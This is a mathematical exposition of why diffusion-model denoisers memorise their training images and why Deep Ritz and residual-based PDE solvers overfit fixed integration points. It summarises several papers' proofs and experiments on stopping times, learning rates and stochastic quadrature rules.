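A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. At each noise level σ it needs a denoiser, a function D that takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. Let X be a clean image, written as a list of numbers, and let ξ be a list of independent standard normal numbers. The population loss is

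L(D) = E[|D(X + σξ) − X|²].

This is the squared loss again, with the noisy image as the input and the clean image as the output. The best denoiser is therefore the conditional mean of the clean image given the noisy one. With training images x₁, …, xₙ, the training loss is

L_n(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[|D(xᵢ + σξ) − xᵢ|²].

This formula keeps the mean over the noise because training uses a fixed sample of images but draws fresh noise at every step, as Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taking a Big Step*.

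When the clean image is xᵢ, the noisy image has a density at x proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²). Up to a constant factor, then,

L_n(D) = ∫ Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²) |D(x) − xᵢ|² dx.

If D can be any function, we can minimise the integrand at each x separately. A weighted sum of squared distances is smallest at the weighted average, so the minimiser is

D_n(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) xᵢ, where wᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − xⱼ|²/2σ²).

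*Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images. The score equals (D(x) − x)/σ², so either the score or the denoiser D can be computed from the other.

Suppose that each "image" is a single number from a standard normal distribution and that the training set consists of −1 and +1. The formula reduces to D_n(x) = tanh(x/σ²). For σ = 0.1 and a noisy value x = 0.5, the weight on −1 is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight on +1, so the minimiser returns 1.00. The population optimum, x/(1 + σ²), returns 0.495. With so little noise, a value of 0.5 almost certainly came from a number close to 0.5, but the training set contains no such number.

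The two denoisers differ much less when there is more noise. At σ = 2 and x = 0.5, the minimiser returns 0.124 and the population optimum returns 0.100.

At σ = 0.1, the population optimum x/1.01 has a loss of 0.0099 both on the population and on the training points −1 and +1. The minimiser of the training loss has a training loss of almost zero but a population loss of about 0.40, forty times the lowest possible. Chebyshev's inequality applies to x/1.01, or to any other denoiser chosen before the training set is drawn. Even with only two training points, it guarantees that the training loss of x/1.01 is within 0.0005 of the population loss with probability at least 95 per cent. It gives no such guarantee for the minimiser, which is a different step function for each training set. Drawing fresh noise does not help, because every noisy value still comes from one of the same two points.

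### Why sampling returns the training set

To generate an image, a program starts at a high noise level with a random x and lowers σ gradually to zero. In the deterministic version that Baptista and colleagues analyse, x follows the equation

dx/dσ = (x − D(x))/σ,

so each small reduction in σ moves x towards the denoiser's current estimate.

When the data are standard normal and the denoiser is the population optimum, the right-hand side is xσ/(1 + σ²), and the solution is proportional to √(1 + σ²). A solution that starts at x = 5 when σ = 10 ends at 5/√101, about 0.50, when σ = 0. Starting values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + σ² end as new draws from the standard normal distribution.

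With D_n instead, the same start ends at exactly 1. Once σ is small compared with the distances between training points, D_n puts nearly all its weight on the point xᵢ nearest to x. The equation becomes dx/dσ ≈ (x − xᵢ)/σ, so the distance from x to xᵢ shrinks in proportion to σ and reaches zero. Every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1, while zero stays at zero because it is equally far from both points.

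Baptista and colleagues prove more generally that every limit point of a path is either a training point or equally close to two or more training points. They conjecture that a path from a random start has probability zero of ending at one of these equidistant points. In their numerical test, with 20 training points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, paths from 30 random starts converged to training points at the predicted rate.

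They then added a penalty on the size of the score, which replaces the equation with

dx/dσ = σ(x − D_n(x))/(σ² + c)

for a constant c > 0. Near a training point, the distance now shrinks in proportion to √(σ² + c), so it no longer reaches zero. With c = 0.00001, all of 1,000 generated points lay within 0.01 of a training point. With c = 0.01 or more, most did not. The penalty prevents exact copies, but the weights still collapse onto one training point at the end, so the results tend to stay near the training set. Baptista and colleagues also tested a correction that shrinks the score wherever the estimated density of noisy points is low. It had a similar effect, and an existing theory shows how to choose its constant so that the estimated score converges to the true one as n grows. However, it requires a sum over the whole training set at every step, which may be too expensive for large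 data sets.

### Capacity and training time

Commercial image generators reproduce some of their training images, but most of what they generate is new. They minimise the same kind of loss, so something must keep them away from D_n.

One possible reason is limited capacity. Suppose the class F contains only linear denoisers, D(x) = ax. Training on −1 and +1 gives a = 1/(1 + σ²), so the learned denoiser returns 0.495 at x = 0.5. This matches the population optimum exactly only because the mean square of the two training points equals the population variance. A linear denoiser cannot form a step between the training points, so it cannot copy them. But sampling with it always produces a normal distribution, which describes photographs poorly.

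In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) describe limited capacity as the prevailing explanation for why denoisers don't memorize their training images, and show that it is incomplete. They trained networks with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. Even the largest set contains about 50 million numbers, a tenth as many as the weights. At intervals during the 262,144 training steps, they generated 32,768 images and counted copies. A generated image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

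At first the training loss and the loss on 1,024 held-out images fell together. Later they separated, and the networks started to produce copies of training images. This onset came after a training time roughly proportional to the number of training images. By the end of training, 1 per cent of generated images were copies for the largest training set, and up to 100 per cent were copies for the smaller ones. When Favero and colleagues stopped the run on 16,384 images at the onset, they found no copies. Image quality was also best at about that point, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 5.4. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

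In another experiment, they trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 photographs of celebrity faces each and generated images from the same random noise. Before they began copying their training images, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Afterwards, each network's images drifted towards its own training set. The early denoisers therefore reflected the distribution of faces more than the particular sample.

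Favero and colleagues use a kernel model, which treats the learned function as a linear combination of fixed features, to explain when copying starts. At low noise, the score of the training set equals the population score plus a narrow correction around each of the n training images. Each correction affects only about 1/n of the loss, so gradient descent learns it at a rate of order 1/n. The time needed to learn the population score does not depend on n. Copying therefore starts after a time proportional to n, which at a fixed batch size is about the same number of passes over the data for any n.

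The same pattern appeared in a text model with 165 million weights, trained on 64 to 1,024 sequences. But stopping training before memorisation starts does not ensure that a model has learned enough. In tests on artificial sentences from a grammar with several levels of rules, models with moderate training sets learned only the lowest levels before they started to memorise. Models with larger training sets learned the whole grammar first.

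### Large learning rates

Training can also fail to reach D_n because its steps are too large. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. Training can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η.

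Wu and colleagues apply this to two-layer networks with one-dimensional data. The minimiser D_n changes steeply between neighbouring training points. In the example with −1 and +1, its slope at zero is 1/σ², or 100. They prove that the training loss has high curvature at any network close to the minimiser. So for small enough σ, training with a learning rate above a certain multiple of σ² cannot settle at a network whose training loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum.

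However, the theorem guarantees only a very small gap between the model and the minimiser. Its lower bound on the excess training loss falls as the permitted size of the output weights grows. If that size is large enough for the networks to approximate the minimiser, as Wu and colleagues suggest, the bound is of order σ²⁰. This rules out an exact match but would allow a model that copies its training data almost perfectly.

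The experiments show a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 10 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, with more epochs at smaller learning rates to keep the runs comparable. With a learning rate of 0.05, generated points clustered around the training points. With a learning rate of 2, they spread out and resembled a normal distribution fitted to the training data. Because the true distribution was normal, this test could not show whether a large learning rate helps a network learn more complicated distributions or only keeps it nearly linear. Wu and colleagues note that their results do not guarantee that larger learning rates produce better samples.

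### Overfitting without copying

In the experiments on images, held-out loss rose as copies of training images appeared. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, show that the two effects need not occur together. They analyse kernel models that describe very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, when the number of training points n is comparable to the number of dimensions d.

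As training continues, the denoiser passes through three phases:

1. It is approximately linear, learns the covariance of the data and performs well on new noisy points.
2. The training loss approaches zero. The denoiser develops a narrow bump around each training point, and everywhere else it loses the covariance and acts as if the data were pure noise.
3. After much longer training, it approaches the exact minimiser D_n, and sampling returns the training points.

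In the second phase, the training loss is close to zero but the model does not copy its training data. Sampling paths in high dimensions almost never come near the bumps, so the bumps have no effect on the generated points. Benign overfitting in linear regression has a similar explanation, since the part of the solution that fits the noise hardly affects new predictions. Here, however, the overfitting is harmful, because the part of the denoiser that acts on new points gets worse at almost the same time as the training loss approaches zero.

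A lower denoising loss also does not always mean better samples. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared several rules for when to stop training at each noise level σ. When sampling stopped slightly before σ reached zero, the rule with the lowest population loss sometimes produced a distribution slightly further from the true one than a rule with a higher loss did.

With n comparable to d, and under the theory's assumptions about the data, these kernel models can generate only distributions that are approximately normal, even when the true distribution is not. The theory therefore does not explain how diffusion models generate realistic photographs. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect that generating other distributions requires networks that learn their own features, architectures suited to the data, or data with few underlying dimensions.

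### An energy with no minimum

An equation solver's sample points are just locations, so drawing new ones takes almost no compute. Many programs still choose them once and reuse them throughout training, which can cause a worse failure than memorisation.

Consider the equation −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends. It describes the shape u of a stretched string under a load f. The solution u\* minimises the Ritz energy

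L(u) = ∫₀¹ (½u′(x)² − f(x)u(x)) dx.

To see this, write u = u\* + h, where h is also zero at both ends. The terms that are linear in h are ∫(u\*′h′ − fh), and integration by parts turns them into −∫(u\*″ + f)h, which is zero. What remains is

L(u) − L(u\*) = ½ ∫₀¹ (u′ − u\*′)² dx,

so the excess loss is half the squared L2 distance between the slopes. The Deep Ritz method takes u to be a neural network and trains it to minimise the average

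L_n(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ (½u′(xᵢ)² − f(xᵢ)u(xᵢ)).

If f = 1 and the sample points x₁, …, xₙ lie strictly inside the interval, a function u can climb from 0 to a height A before the first point, stay at A until after the last one, and then drop back to 0. Its slope is zero at every sample point, so the first term of L_n vanishes and L_n(u) = −A. Increasing A makes the training loss as low as we like, so it has no minimum. If f varies, u can still be flat at each sample point, with a large value of the same sign as f there, and change steeply between points.

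The true energy of such a function is very large. With 20 evenly spaced points, the first at 0.025, the climb and the drop can each have a width of 0.02. For A = 10, the training loss is −10, but the slopes of the climb and the drop are ±500 and the true energy is about 4,990. The solution u\* = x(1 − x)/2 has an energy of −1/24, or about −0.042.

If the points are random, Chebyshev's inequality again applies to any function chosen before they are drawn. For u\*, the quantity being averaged has variance 1/180, so with 1,000 points the training loss is within 0.011 of −0.042 with probability at least 95 per cent. The inequality also applies to the function with A = 10 and ramps of width 0.02. Each random point has a 4 per cent chance of landing on a ramp, so the chance that all 1,000 points miss both ramps is about 2 in 10¹⁸. But any finite number of random points almost surely leaves gaps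 at both ends of the interval, and a function chosen after the draw can have its ramps in those gaps. The training loss therefore has no lower limit for any n, even though the true energy has one.

Standard quadrature rules, which estimate integrals from fixed, carefully chosen points, do not avoid the problem. Their error bounds depend on the integrand's derivatives, which training can make arbitrarily large.

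### Experiments with fixed points

Rivera, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *On quadrature rules for solving Partial Differential Equations using Neural Networks*, observed this failure in small networks with 10 hidden units and 31 weights. They trained the networks to solve two equations on the interval from 0 to 10, with exact solutions x^0.7 and x². They split the interval into 4 equal parts for the first equation and 10 for the second, and used three fixed sample points in each part. By 40,000 training steps for the first equation and 200,000 for the second, the loss had fallen below the energy of the exact solution. Both networks were almost flat at the sample points in the first part of the interval, very steep between them, and far from the exact solution.

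A model can overfit even when its loss cannot fall below zero. Many solvers minimise the average squared residual, here the average of (u″ + f)², which is zero for the exact solution. For an equation whose solution is zero everywhere, Rivera and colleagues give a function that satisfies the equation at three sample points and is far from zero elsewhere.

They tried several remedies that keep the points fixed between most steps. One replaces the network's output with straight segments, whose energy the program can calculate accurately. Another compares the estimated integral over each part of the interval with the sum of the estimates over its two halves, and adds points where the two differ. For both equations, this method added points only in the first part of the interval, where the network had been overfitting, and the solutions were then accurate.

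Rivera and colleagues' third remedy adds an upper bound on the integration error, calculated from the network's weights, to the training loss. Like the uniform bounds described earlier, it holds for every network with the given architecture, so the sum is never below the true energy. For the equation with solution x², whose energy is −666.67, a network trained on 50 points without the bound overfitted within 5,000 epochs. Adding the bound gave an estimated energy of −666.07 and a good solution. With 20 points, the bound was so large that it dominated the loss, and the estimate was −622. The method also requires a smooth solution, so they did not apply it to x^0.7, whose slope is infinite at zero.

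For problems in more than three or four dimensions, they recommend ordinary Monte Carlo sampling with random points.

### Redrawing the points

If the program draws new random points at every step, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true energy, for the same reasons as in single-pass training. If the network develops a steep ramp between the current points, a new point will probably land on the ramp within a few steps, and the large slope there will produce a strong correction.

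Taylor and Pardo (2025), in *Stochastic Quadrature Rules for Solving PDEs using Neural Networks*, reproduced the failure by training a network of 1,951 weights on 20 fixed points. Within 4,000 steps, the network developed large jumps between the points. Redrawing the points prevents such jumps but makes every gradient noisy. In theory, if the learning rate falls as 1/k, where k is the number of steps, the error falls no faster than 1/√k, times a constant that depends on the gradient's variance.

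Drawing one random point from each of N equal cells of the interval spreads the points out and reduces this variance. Within a cell of width 1/N, a smooth integrand varies by order 1/N, so the cell's contribution to the integral has an error of order 1/N² and a variance of order 1/N⁴. The N cells are sampled independently, so their variances add up to order 1/N³, compared with 1/N for ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate is still unbiased, and for a fixed integrand Chebyshev's inequality applies with the smaller variance.

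Placing two points symmetrically about the centre of each cell makes the rule exact for linear functions, because the errors on the two sides cancel. In one dimension, a rule with three points per cell is exact for cubic polynomials. The table gives the order of the variance for smooth integrands, where N is the total number of points.

| Rule | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
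|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | N⁻¹ | N⁻¹ | N⁻¹ |
| One random point per cell | N⁻³ | N⁻² | N^(−5/3) |
| Symmetric pair, exact for linear functions | N⁻⁵ | N⁻³ | N^(−7/3) |
| Exact for cubic polynomials | N⁻⁹ | N⁻⁵ | N^(−11/3) |

These rates hold only when there are enough points to resolve the integrand. In tests on a fixed integrand in one dimension, the cubic rule with 96 points had a variance almost ten orders of magnitude below that of ordinary sampling. The rules differed little until the number of points reached about 100 in two dimensions and almost 1,000 in three.

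During training, the advantage also depended on the number of points. With 6 points per step in one dimension, Taylor and Pardo found errors of about 3 per cent for every rule. With 32 points, each increase in the order of the rule reduced the error. With 252 points, the pair and cubic rules had almost identical errors, and ordinary sampling had an error about ten times larger.

A two-dimensional experiment compared ordinary sampling with a rule that is exact for quadratic polynomials on triangular cells. The rule did slightly better with 128 points than ordinary sampling did with 2,312, although their loss estimates had almost the same variance, 0.028 and 0.030 respectively. The rule did better because training follows the gradient, and the gradient's total variance was 0.50 for the rule and 1.97 for ordinary sampling.

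### A small bias that training magnifies

The pair rule is unbiased because each of its points is uniformly distributed in the cell. Taylor and Pardo also tested a version that draws one point independently in each half of the cell and adjusts the two weights so that the rule is exact for linear functions. This version is biased because, on average, it weights the integrand by 2 at the centre of each cell and by about 0.61 at the edges, when the weight should be 1 throughout.

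For any fixed smooth function, this bias vanishes as the cells shrink, because the function hardly changes within a cell. But the minimiser can change with the cells. However small they are, it can concentrate its slope near the edges of each one, where the loss penalises slope less. Taylor and Pardo show that as the cells shrink, the minimisers converge to the solution of a different equation, in which the harmonic mean of the weights multiplies u″. This mean is about 0.91, so the limiting solution is about 10 per cent too large everywhere.

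In an experiment with 64 points and 50,000 steps, the biased rule drove the average loss below the true minimum, and the slopes of the solution were clearly wrong. The symmetric pair reached an error of about 0.2 per cent. When the cells are very small, a real network may do better than the exact minimiser because networks are slow to learn rapid oscillations.

### Losses whose noise disappears

The sampled gradient of the Ritz energy is noisy even at the exact solution. If a small change in the weights changes u in the direction h, the corresponding gradient is the integral of u′h′ − fh. This integral is zero at the solution, but the integrand usually is not. For example, with f = 1 and h = x(1 − x), the integrand is 3(x − ½)² − ¼, which has mean zero and variance 0.05.

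Herrera, Taylor and colleagues (2026) adopt the cubic rule in *RUNNs* and compare the Ritz energy with the squared residual. The gradient of (u″ + f)² in the direction h is 2(u″ + f)h″, which is zero at every point once u solves the equation. Its variance therefore falls as u approaches the solution, just as noise-free data remove one source of error in regression. But the squared residual involves second derivatives, which may not exist where a material changes abruptly, for example from metal to plastic.

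For such problems, Duque-Salazar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep FOSLS for Transmission Problems*, introduce the flux as a second unknown function. In heat conduction, this is the rate at which heat flows through the material. One squared term of their loss measures how far the flux is from the value implied by the temperature's slope, and another measures how far it is from balancing the heat sources. Both terms use only first derivatives and are zero at the solution, so the variance of the gradient falls with the loss. Duque-Salazar and colleagues also prove that, with suitable weights, the exact loss is between one eighth and two times the squared error, however sharply the materials differ. A low exact loss therefore guarantees an accurate solution, but a low average at fixed sample points does not, so their program uses random integration points.
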